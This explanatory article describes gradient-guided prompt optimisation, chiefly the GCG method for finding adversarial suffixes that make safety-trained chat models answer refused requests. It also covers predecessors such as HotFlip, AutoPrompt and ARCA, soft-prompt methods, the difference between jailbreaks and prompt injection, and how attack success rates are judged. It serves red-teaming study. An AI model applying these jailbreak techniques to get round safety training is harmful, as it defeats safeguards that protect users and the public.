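# Gradient-guided token optimisation: attacking and steering language models through their prompts

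## What does it mean to optimise a prompt?

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it writes its reply. Optimising a prompt means using a computer program to search for one that makes the model produce a chosen output, rather than trying out wordings by hand. In gradient-guided token optimisation, the program uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each part of the prompt would affect the probability of the chosen output. The program swaps a piece of the prompt for a more promising one, checks the result, and repeats this a few hundred times. The final prompt is often a jumble of word fragments and punctuation.

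The technique is best known as an attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for strings that, when appended to a request, lead safety-trained chat models to answer what they would otherwise refuse. People had already written such attacks by hand, which took ingenuity and gave uneven results. The same method can also target harmless outputs, such as an apology or the name of a fruit.

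### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word pieces and symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Software splits the text into tokens and passes the model each token's number in the list. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. The older Llama 2 has 32,000.

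A token's number is only a label, so token 501 has no more in common with token 502 than with token 30,000. The model therefore first replaces each number with an embedding, a vector of often several thousand numbers whose values are learned in training. It can do this by looking up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix, but the same step can be written as a multiplication. The token is represented by a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a one at the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. In a toy vocabulary of "cat", "dog", "tea" and "sky", the one-hot vector for "tea" is (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the embedding matrix gives the third row, just as the lookup would. Writing the lookup as a multiplication makes it possible to use calculus to work out how the output would respond if the one shrank a little and one of the zeros grew, which is the starting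 point for GCG.

The model uses the embeddings to compute the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. These probabilities add up to one, and in principle none of them is exactly zero. To produce a reply, software picks a token (the most likely one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

### Chat templates and refusals

Chat models also only continue a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains. A piece of formatting code called the chat template joins all the messages into one sequence and puts reserved tokens between them to mark whose turn it is. Google's technical report *Gemma* (2024) gives an example in which the user types "Knock knock." The model receives a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the user's text, a marker that closes the turn, another opening marker and the word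 "model". The natural continuation is then "Who's there?"

The markers differ between models and, according to Hugging Face, even between models that share the same base. Many templates also leave room for a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service, although *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) notes that Gemma's has no such slot. Much of the sequence is therefore fixed for someone optimising a prompt. A person at a chat window controls only the user's turn, so an optimised string has to be placed there, often with a system prompt before it and always with the marker for the model's turn after it.

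Refusals come from training in this same format. After initial training on a large amount of text, developers train the model on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and is adjusted towards those that score well. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) explains that the user's turn may contain harmful requests, rudeness or typos, while the assistant's turn shows a model that follows instructions within limits, and that training optimises only the assistant's text. The model learns that after certain requests an apology is likely and "Sure" is unlikely. This training doesn't reduce the probability of any reply to zero, so an optimiser can still search for a prompt that makes an unlikely reply more probable.

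### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and access

An input that gets past this training is a jailbreak. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, has complained. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, and prompt injection by its mechanism. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content that the model would refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted text.

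Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a line that makes the model end its summary with the word "banana". This is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety training forbids "banana". A user who persuades a model with no system prompt to answer a request it had refused has jailbroken it without injecting anything. The attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, whereas indirect injection usually comes from someone else, through web pages, emails or documents that the model reads on the user's behalf. Optimised strings can serve either purpose, and *SoK* lists meaningless token sequences, which came out of jailbreak research, among its injection techniques.

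The attacker's access to the model also matters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's access and knowledge. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients, as anyone who has downloaded an open model does. Black-box access means being able only to send and receive text. GCG needs white-box access because it computes gradients, so to attack a closed model with GCG, an attacker has to optimise a string on an open one and hope that it transfers.

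### The search as a formula

Let $x$ stand for all the tokens that the search may not change (system prompt, request, template markers), $s$ for the $L$ tokens it may choose, each from a vocabulary of size $V$, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the target string. The token-forcing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the task is to find, among the $V^L$ possible strings $s$, the one with the smallest loss. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability of one target token, given everything before it, including the earlier target tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to produce the target.

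Suppose the request is "What colour is the sky?" and the target is two tokens, "Bright" and "green". In this invented example, the model without an optimised string might give "Bright" a probability of 0.02 and "green" a probability of 0.10 once "Bright" is in place. With natural logarithms, the loss is 3.91 + 2.30 = 6.21, and the probability of the whole target is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. A candidate string that raises the two probabilities to 0.50 and 0.80 reduces the loss to 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.92 (rounded after adding), and the model produces the target two times in five. Another candidate that raises "Bright" to 0.90 but lowers "green" to 0.01 has a loss of 4.71, because a single improbable token makes the whole target improbable.

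For a jailbreak, Zou and colleagues target only the opening of a reply, a phrase of the form "Sure, here is" followed by the content of the request, and rely on the model to continue in the same vein. They give two reasons for not targeting a complete harmful answer. Some other wording may be easier to elicit, and any one answer fits only one request, whereas they wanted a universal string that works on many. The target repeats the request because "Sure" alone would also become likely if the string were an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke.

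### Why the search is hard

With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰. Checking a trillion every second would take about 10⁶⁰ times the age of the universe. With Gemma 3's larger vocabulary, the number of strings rises to about 10¹⁰⁸.

Experience before GCG suggested that working strings are hard to find. Zou and colleagues recall that earlier researchers had tried automatic search against chat models and reported that they could not produce reliable attacks. The size of the search space alone doesn't explain this difficulty, since random guessing would soon succeed if one string in a thousand worked. Improving a string one token at a time by trying every option also takes a lot of computation. With twenty positions and 32,000 options for each, a single change takes 640,000 runs of the model.

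Research on adversarial inputs developed largely around images, where the problem is much easier. A pixel's brightness is a number, usually stored as an integer from 0 to 255, and the steps are small enough to treat it as continuous. The attacker computes the gradient, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats. The classifier's label changes, while the picture looks the same to a person. Tokens are discrete, so no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". A search can settle on a point between their embeddings, which gives a soft prompt, but nobody can type such a point into a chat window. A search over real tokens has to replace one token with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of that replacement because it describes very small changes.

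### Measuring success

A prompt can reach a low loss and still fail. Cakar and colleagues point out that GCG assumes the first few tokens of a reply determine the rest, but a model can open with "Sure" and then refuse. *AmpleGCG* (2024) examined the candidate strings that GCG tried against Llama 2 and found that loss was a poor guide to which ones worked. Researchers therefore report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack has its intended effect, as decided by a stated judge.

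The intended effect can be strict or loose, and AdvBench, a benchmark by Zou and colleagues, includes both kinds. In one half, the model has to output an exact string, which is easy to check. In the other half, it has to make a reasonable attempt to follow an instruction, and Zou and colleagues allowed that a human might have to judge whether it did.

Human judges are slow, so most studies automate the decision, and the cheapest way is to search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of 30 such phrases, has at least ten characters and does not open with a provider's block or error message. This check is free, instant and perfectly repeatable, but it errs in both directions. It counts a reply that apologises and then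 complies as a refusal, and it counts nonsense or an unusually worded refusal as a success.

The alternative is a judge that reads the answer, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a large language model with written instructions. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues applied both kinds of check to GCG on 50 AdvBench requests per model. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Tan, Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Cakar and colleagues used two safety classifiers, which agreed.

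| Model under GCG attack | Study | ASR by refusal phrases | ASR by a judge that reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 34% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | Nguyen and colleagues | 90% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | Nguyen and colleagues | 74% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | Cakar and colleagues | 76% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Tan and colleagues | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tan and colleagues | 68.7% | 39.9% |

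The drop from 76% to zero needs careful interpretation. The phrase check in that experiment already scored 39% with no attack, so about half of the 76% was there before GCG was applied. The zero is also not an upper limit on GCG's success against Llama 2. Cakar and colleagues ran a short search of 200 steps, while Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps against the same model and reported 84% on requests the search had not seen.

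A reply can pass the refusal-phrase check without answering the request. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from a different attack, which translates the request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attack scored 96.0% when replies were checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged them. They found that 31 of 50 final replies from Vicuna simply translated the request back into English.

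Judges that read the answer also disagree with each other. Nguyen and colleagues ran a trained classifier on the GCG replies from Llama 2 as well, and it counted 4% as successes, compared with 18% for the language model judge. On an attack that wraps the request in nested science fiction, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the language model found 56. They had no independent human labels to check either judge against, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate.

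The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Studies commonly count a request as a success if any one of several replies passes, and an attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending Llama 2 each of the 50 requests a hundred times, unaltered, with ordinary random sampling. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase. The language-model judge found a real success for half of the requests, while an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. The same requests had scored 0% when asked only once. An attack that gets many tries per request should therefore have to beat the 50% rate.

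## How does a gradient choose which token to change?

Running the model on every possible single-token replacement takes too much compute, but a gradient can be used to estimate how each replacement would change the loss, with only one forward pass and one backward pass. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model, from the prompt to the next-token probabilities. A backward pass works back through the same calculation to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each number, including the input embeddings. The estimates are rough, so GCG and the methods closest to it use them only to shortlist tokens, then run the model on prompts with replacements from that list.

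### Estimating the effect of one replacement

If we hold every token in the string fixed except one, the loss depends only on that token's embedding $e$. The gradient $g$ has one entry for each entry of $e$, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that entry of $e$ rises. If the first entry of $g$ is 2, then raising the first entry of $e$ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02.

Replacing the token changes $e$ to some other embedding $e'$. If the rates stayed the same all the way from $e$ to $e'$, the change in the loss would be

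$$\mathcal{L}(e') - \mathcal{L}(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot g$$

The dot on the right stands for the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. The approximation is first-order, meaning it uses the slope of the loss and ignores its curvature. A negative result predicts a lower loss, and so a better string.

For example, suppose that embeddings have two entries, that $e$ = (1, 0) and $g$ = (2, −1), and that the vocabulary contains three other tokens.

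| Candidate | Embedding $e'$ | $e' - e$ | Estimated change in loss | Distance from $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | 1.41 |
| B | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.5 |
| C | (−2, 0) | (−3, 0) | −6 + 0 = −6 | 3 |

C has the best score, but it is also furthest from the current token, and the gradient describes the loss only near $e$. Suppose the loss curves upwards, so that the true change is the estimate plus the square of the distance. Candidate A then lowers the loss by 1 (−3 + 2) and B lowers it by 0.75 (−1 + 0.25), while C raises it by 3 (−6 + 9). A program that relied on the estimates alone would pick C, so it would need to run the model on all three candidates to find that A is best.

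### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

The one-hot vector turns this into a single calculation for all tokens. Let $u$ be the one-hot vector at the position and $E$ the embedding matrix, which has one row for each of the $V$ tokens. Since multiplying $u$ by $E$ gives the embedding, the loss is also a function of $u$, and the chain rule of calculus gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_u \mathcal{L} = E\,g$$

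The result has $V$ entries, and the entry for token $i$ is the dot product of that token's embedding with $g$. In the example, the entries are 2 for the current token, −1 for A, 1 for B and −4 for C. Subtracting the current token's 2 from the others gives −3, −1 and −6, the same scores as before. The calculation treats the entries of $u$ as free to take any value, but only vectors with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere represent real tokens.

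Every position in the string feeds into the same loss, so one backward pass yields a separate $g$ for each position. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, multiplying each $g$ by $E$ produces 640,000 estimates. Subtracting the current token's entry shifts every score at a position by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking within that position, but it does matter when a program compares swaps at different positions.

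### How reliable the estimates are

Zou and colleagues describe the gradients as very noisy. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured this noise for a different objective, which was to find prompts that strongly activate individual features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to one kind of input, such as text about magnets.

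For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues revisited the prompts that GCG had passed through in earlier runs. For each prompt, they generated 64 replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores and recorded which replacements improved the prompt. Improvements were almost as common near the bottom of that list as near the top, but the best-scored tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When the researchers drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with good scores produced more improvements than those with bad scores. The gradient therefore helps separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, but a token's exact rank on the shortlist is a poor predictor of whether it will help at all.

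They also found that the gradient underrates certain tokens. They generated another 64 replacements using tokens to which the model assigned high probability at that position. Some of these improved the prompt even though the gradient had ranked them among the worst in the vocabulary. Most tokens near the bottom of the ranking were punctuation and formatting marks.

These features may be harder to optimise for than a target string. Some respond to a single token, so the gradient gives little guidance until the search happens to find that token. The token-forcing loss sums contributions from several target tokens and may change more smoothly, so the figures for Gemma's features can't be taken directly as the error in an ordinary GCG run.

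### From HotFlip to ARCA

GCG is the latest of five closely related searches. The one-hot gradient came into use with *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them by topic. HotFlip swaps characters to raise the loss on the correct topic. It writes each swap as a vector with −1 at the old character and 1 at the new one, so the swap's estimated effect is the difference between two entries of the one-hot gradient. It compares these differences across every position and every character in the alphabet. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because all the later letters of the word move along by one. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved a story about Soweto from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

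Because a single swap is often not enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partly changed versions of a text, extends each by one more change and retains the best. The program takes a fresh gradient after each change and scores a sequence of changes by adding up their estimated effects on the loss. For a beam of width $b$ and $r$ changes, this takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every option would take on the order of $brLV$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $V$ the size of the alphabet. With a beam of ten and up to a tenth of the characters changed, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence.

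HotFlip ranks possible replacements without measuring the exact loss of each one. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adds that measurement. Its method searches for a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen output when placed before or after any text in a dataset. The program averages the gradient over a batch of texts to favour replacements that help on many inputs. It then lists the best-scored tokens for each position in the trigger, works through the positions from left to right, and measures the loss that each listed token gives on the batch. The lists held between 20 and 100 tokens, depending on the task. With 20 candidates per position and a beam of one, a three-token trigger takes 60 measurements per sweep.

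Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the triggers, as one would expect if the top score is often misleading. A wider beam helped considerably against question-answering models but hardly at all against classifiers. For every model they attacked, scoring the vocabulary by brute-force multiplication with the embedding matrix took less computation than a forward pass. They also tried moving the embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and then taking the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly.

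*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) adapted this search to write prompts that draw out what a model learned in training. At each step, it takes one position in the prompt, ranks the vocabulary by gradient, tests each of the top $k$ tokens with a forward pass, and keeps the best. The sentiment experiments set $k$ to 10 or 100. AutoPrompt ranks tokens on one batch of examples and tests them on another, which guards against choosing tokens that work only on the examples used to rank them. It also checks each new prompt on held-out data and returns the best one from the whole search. Zou and colleagues credit AutoPrompt with introducing the forward-pass check, but the trigger search had used it a year earlier.

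All of these methods take the gradient at the current token. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, changed this because the estimate gets worse with distance, and most tokens in a vocabulary are not close to the current one. Their algorithm, ARCA, puts several random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ into the position in turn, takes the gradient at each, and scores every token $v$ with the average:

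$$\text{score}(v) = e_v \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_{e_{v_j}} \mathcal{L}$$

The toy example shows how averaging can help. With the curved loss assumed there, the gradient is (0, 1) at A, (1, −1) at B and (−4, −1) at C, which average to (−1, −0.33). The scores are then −0.33 for A, −0.5 for B and 2 for C. Averaging correctly ranks C last but reverses A and B. ARCA therefore measures the exact objective for the best-scored tokens before it replaces one. Like AutoPrompt, it changes one position at a time. The extra gradients take little extra compute because the program calculates them as a batch in one backward pass.

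Jones and colleagues tested the methods by searching for prompts that would make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write a given comment of up to three tokens. On the three-token comments, ARCA succeeded in 58% of runs on average, AutoPrompt in 29%, and GBDA, a method that searches over continuous vectors, in 4%. These rates exclude comments that no method reached in any run, since some outputs may be impossible to obtain from GPT-2. They attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt in this test to the averaging, and conjecture that it helps because it reduces variance and describes the loss better at a distance.

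ARCA can also search for the output along with the prompt, for instance when an auditor wants any output with a certain property. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how likely the token itself is given the earlier ones. So at the last output token, the gradient of the model's log-probability is zero. ARCA takes the token's own probability directly from the forward pass and adds it to the score.

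### The steps of GCG

Ideally, a search would try every single-token replacement, make the one that lowers the loss most, and repeat. That takes too much computation, so in GCG, Zou and colleagues approximate it by shortlisting replacements at every position and trying a random sample from those lists. In their main experiments, the string being optimised has 20 tokens.

Take the request "What colour is the sky?" and the target "Bright green" again, with a row of exclamation marks after the request as the starting string. GCG repeats these steps:

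1. Run one forward pass and one backward pass to get the one-hot gradient at each of the 20 positions.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the lowest gradient entries.
3. Make 512 copies of the string. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and measure the token-forcing loss of each.
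5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again from it.

The lists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 of the 640,000 possible swaps. Each step tests 512 of these, which is a tenth of the lists and 0.08% of all single swaps. After 500 steps, GCG has made 500 × 512 = 256,000 loss evaluations and 500 backward passes. Testing every possible replacement just once would take 640,000 evaluations, so GCG makes 500 successive replacements with 40% as many. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives about 200 tests per step, but the published experiments used 512.

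The gradient determines which 256 tokens are on a list, but the random choice in step 3 gives each of them the same chance. This fits the finding that a token's place on the list is only weakly related to whether it helps, but it also means that GCG is no more likely to test the few top tokens that account for the largest gains than the rest.

Step 5 compares the 512 copies only with one another, not with the current string. In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues wrote it, the best copy always replaces the current string, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. Results also vary between runs because of the randomness. In the experiments on Gemma's features, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. The gap between the best and worst final activation was typically about a fifth of the highest activation that ordinary text in a dataset had produced.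 Starting from text written by the model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

An attacker at a chat window types text, not tokens, and the tokeniser may split an optimised string differently from how the search built it. For example, two neighbouring word pieces can merge into one token, so the model receives a token sequence that the search never tested. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this in GPT-2 by turning the trigger back into text after each replacement and tokenising it again. The problem rarely affected their search with triggers of three to six tokens, but a 20-token string has more places where it can occur.

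### From one request to many

For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues took the idea of targeting an affirmative opening from two earlier lines of work. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had asked models to start their replies this way, and researchers attacking models that accept images had found that forcing the first token of the reply was often enough.

Asking for the opening in plain words has much less effect. When Zou and colleagues added an instruction to start with "Sure here's", the success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. The loss measures how likely the opening is, so the search can use any tokens that make it likelier, whether or not they make sense as an instruction. Some of the strings it found were still partly legible. One included a phrase that roughly asked for a reply beginning with "Sure", although the search had started from an arbitrary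 string.

To find a universal suffix $s$, the program gives each request its own target and minimises the sum of the losses:

$$\min_s \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_j(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the token-forcing loss for request $j$. The loop stays the same except that GCG sums the gradients of all the requests to make the lists, and sums their losses to choose the winner. Before summing the gradients, it limits each one to a length of one so that a single request with a very steep loss doesn't determine the lists.

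GCG starts by optimising the suffix for one request, and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using every request from the start. It also saves computation early on, because each candidate suffix needs a separate run for every request included so far. With 25 requests, testing 512 candidates takes 12,800 runs per step, so a 500-step search can take up to 6.4 million runs.

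GCG can also add gradients from different models, provided that the models share a vocabulary. The one-hot gradient has one entry per token, so the entries for "tea" in two models describe the same swap. Gradients with respect to the embeddings can't be combined this way, because two models may represent the same token by unrelated vectors, possibly with different numbers of dimensions. Zou and colleagues used the method to optimise a single suffix on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model whose training data included replies from ChatGPT.

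### AdvBench and the results of 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench because existing benchmarks for attacks on language models dealt with tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. AdvBench contains 500 exact strings and 500 instructions, both covering themes such as threats, discrimination, misinformation and cybercrime. The strings run from 3 to 44 tokens and average 16.

A language model without safety training wrote most of AdvBench. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 instructions by hand, showed the model five of them at a time, and had it produce ten more in the same style. This is a quick way to build a benchmark, but the items probably resemble one another more than requests from a wide range of people would. A suffix optimised on some AdvBench instructions may therefore work better on the others than on unfamiliar requests.

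The exact strings test the search more strictly than the instructions do. For a string, the optimised tokens make up the entire user message, and one wrong token in the output counts as a failure. If a model gave each token of a 16-token string a probability of 95%, random sampling would produce the whole string only 44% of the time. For an instruction, the optimised tokens are a suffix to the request, and the model can succeed with many different answers.

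Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt at the same settings: 20 free tokens, lists of 256 candidate tokens, 512 tests per step and 500 steps. For searches with one target at a time, they used the first 100 items from each half of AdvBench. For universal suffixes, they optimised on 25 instructions and tested on 100 others.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Separate suffix for each request | Universal suffix, 25 training requests | Universal suffix, 100 held-out requests |
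|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" also reports tests of two continuous methods, GBDA and PEZ, neither of which produced any exact strings. The paper's results table gives GCG's rate for exact strings on Llama 2 as 57%, though the text once gives it as 55%.

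On Vicuna, the two methods performed similarly on the instructions, since AutoPrompt succeeded almost every time and matched GCG on the held-out requests. The methods differ clearly on the exact strings for both models and on the universal suffixes for Llama 2. With only 100 requests, chance could explain the gap for separate suffixes on Llama 2, 45% against 56%.

On Llama 2, one suffix for many requests did better (84%) than a suffix made specially for each (56%). One possible reason is that optimising on 25 requests favours strings that push the model towards complying in general, whereas a search on one request can end with a string that only makes the opening somewhat more likely. The 84% also rests on less evidence. It describes a single suffix tried on 100 requests, and another search might have produced a better or worse one, while the 56% comes from 100 separate searches.

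These figures come from 2023 models and judging methods, and later studies that judged the content of the replies found much lower rates on Llama 2. GCG was only a small step beyond its predecessors, and Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had taken it sooner. They suspect that researchers were still thinking in terms of text classifiers. An attack on a classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, because a review that changes from "good" to "bad" ought to get a different label. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words and required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one, they could create adversarial versions of only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. A jailbreak search can use any tokens, because no added text is supposed to make a model give a harmful answer.

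### Why searching every position helped

Where each search looks, and whether it checks its estimates, can be set side by side.

| Method | Positions compared at each step | Where it takes the gradient | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | All | Current text | None; ranks by the estimates |
| Universal triggers | Each in turn, left to right | Current trigger, averaged over a batch | Top 20 to 100 tokens per position |
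| AutoPrompt | One | Current prompt, averaged over a batch | Top $k$ tokens |
| ARCA | One | Several random tokens, averaged | Top $k$ tokens |
| GCG | All | Current string | 512 random swaps from the lists |

GCG compares all positions, as HotFlip did, and adds the exact check introduced after HotFlip. Zou and colleagues call the difference from AutoPrompt seemingly minor but its effect surprisingly large. Both methods had the same number of forward passes, which make up nearly all of the computation, so GCG's lead comes from how it used them.

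Testing swaps at many positions probably gives GCG a better chance of finding a good one. GCG tests a tenth of the 5,120 swaps on the 20 lists, so it has about a 10% chance of including the one with the best true effect on the loss. AutoPrompt can test every swap on one list, but if it picks the position without knowing where the best swap is, it has only a 5% chance of picking the right list. The difference is larger if any of the ten best swaps would do. GCG finds at least one of them about 64% of the time, while AutoPrompt's chance is 50% if the ten are at different positions and 5% if they are all at the same one.

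A search confined to one position also runs out of new replacements to test. With a list of 256 tokens, the second half of a batch of 512 can only repeat earlier tests. And if the token at that position already suits the target, none of the replacements may help much. GCG spreads its tests across positions, about 26 to each, so a position with no useful replacements wastes only a small part of the step.

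Over 500 steps these small advantages add up, and they matter most when the model must reproduce a target string exactly. On this task with Vicuna, GCG reached an average loss of 0.1, compared with AutoPrompt's 0.5, which raised the share of strings reproduced in full from 25% to 88%. Zou and colleagues thought that combining ARCA's averaged gradients with a search over all positions might improve GCG further, but they kept the simpler version.

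## Can the search use continuous vectors instead of tokens?

A search can adjust embeddings directly instead of choosing real tokens. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that the model processes like word embeddings but that need not match any real token. Ordinary gradient descent finds good soft prompts easily, but replacing the vectors with real tokens usually makes them ineffective. The first methods for avoiding this problem failed against chat models, but two from 2024 roughly matched GCG and sometimes beat it.

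### Soft prompts

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used soft prompts to adapt a language model to a task without changing its weights. They put free vectors in front of the input embeddings and measured the loss on examples of the task. They then used a backward pass to find how to change each number in the vectors to lower the loss, adjusted every number slightly, and repeated this for 30,000 steps.

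This works because the loss changes smoothly as the vectors move. The program can move them a very short distance, over which the gradient is accurate, and then compute a new gradient, whereas GCG has to jump from token to token.

The largest model in these experiments was a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights. Each free vector contains 4,096 numbers in this model, so a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 numbers to train. On a set of eight language-understanding tasks, a soft prompt of 100 vectors matched the results of retraining the whole model, and even a single vector did well. Smaller models generally needed more vectors, and their soft prompts did worse than retraining.

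### The rounding problem

The obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each vector with the nearest token embedding. Suppose a prompt has one free position, each embedding has two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is 0.1 + 4$a$² + 0.4$b$². The vocabulary has three tokens, and the search starts from "cat".

| Input | Embedding | Distance from the best vector | Loss | Probability of the target |
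|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" (start) | (0, 2) | 2 | 1.7 | 18% |
| "dog" | (1, 0) | 1 | 4.1 | 2% |
| "tea" | (0, −1.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 37% |
| Best free vector | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |

Gradient descent moves the vector from "cat" to (0, 0) and raises the probability of the target from 18% to 90%. The token nearest to that point is "dog", but using it lowers the probability to 2%. The best token, "tea", is further away. Distance predicts the loss poorly here because the loss rises ten times as steeply in one direction as in the other.

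Real searches have the same problem. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, found that rounding at the end made the loss rise sharply. Rounding 20 positions also introduces 20 errors, and the model processes the rounded tokens together.

### Rounding during the search

Rounding after every step avoids an unexpectedly bad result from rounding only at the end, but the search can get stuck. At "cat", the gradient is (0, 1.6). If the program subtracts 0.2 times the gradient, the vector goes from (0, 2) to (0, 1.68). The nearest token is still "cat", so rounding returns the vector to (0, 2), and the same thing happens on the next step.

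*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents PEZ, a method that keeps the unrounded vector. At each step, PEZ finds the nearest token, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unrounded vector. Small steps can then add up until another token becomes the nearest. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from methods for training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values.

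In the example, four steps take the vector to (0, 0.72), where "dog" is nearest. The gradient at "dog" is steep and pushes the vector to (−1.6, 0.72), where "cat" is nearest again. After two more steps, the nearest token is "tea", the best of the three. The next step leads back to "cat", so the program should save the best prompt it has found. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), a comparison of search methods, PEZ runs for 3,000 steps and returns the prompt with the best score.

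Wen and colleagues used PEZ mainly to find prompts that would make an image generator reproduce the content of a given picture. On one dataset, images generated from eight-token PEZ prompts had an average similarity score of 0.70 to the originals, compared with 0.41 for soft prompts of the same length. The researchers had optimised both kinds of prompt on a different model from the image generator, although the two models shared a text encoder. The soft prompts seem to have fitted the model they were optimised on too closely. Soft prompts also can't be transferred between models whose embeddings have different lengths, whereas anyone can type a hard prompt into another model.

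### Searching over token probabilities

At each position, a program can give every token in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights adding up to one, instead of moving an embedding freely. The model then receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Researchers call these weights a relaxation of the one-hot vector because they spread its single 1 over several entries.

Mixtures also have a rounding problem, because the program has to choose a single token to make text. Equal weights on "cat" and "tea" give the vector (0, 0.25) and a target probability of 88%, but neither token alone gets above 37%.

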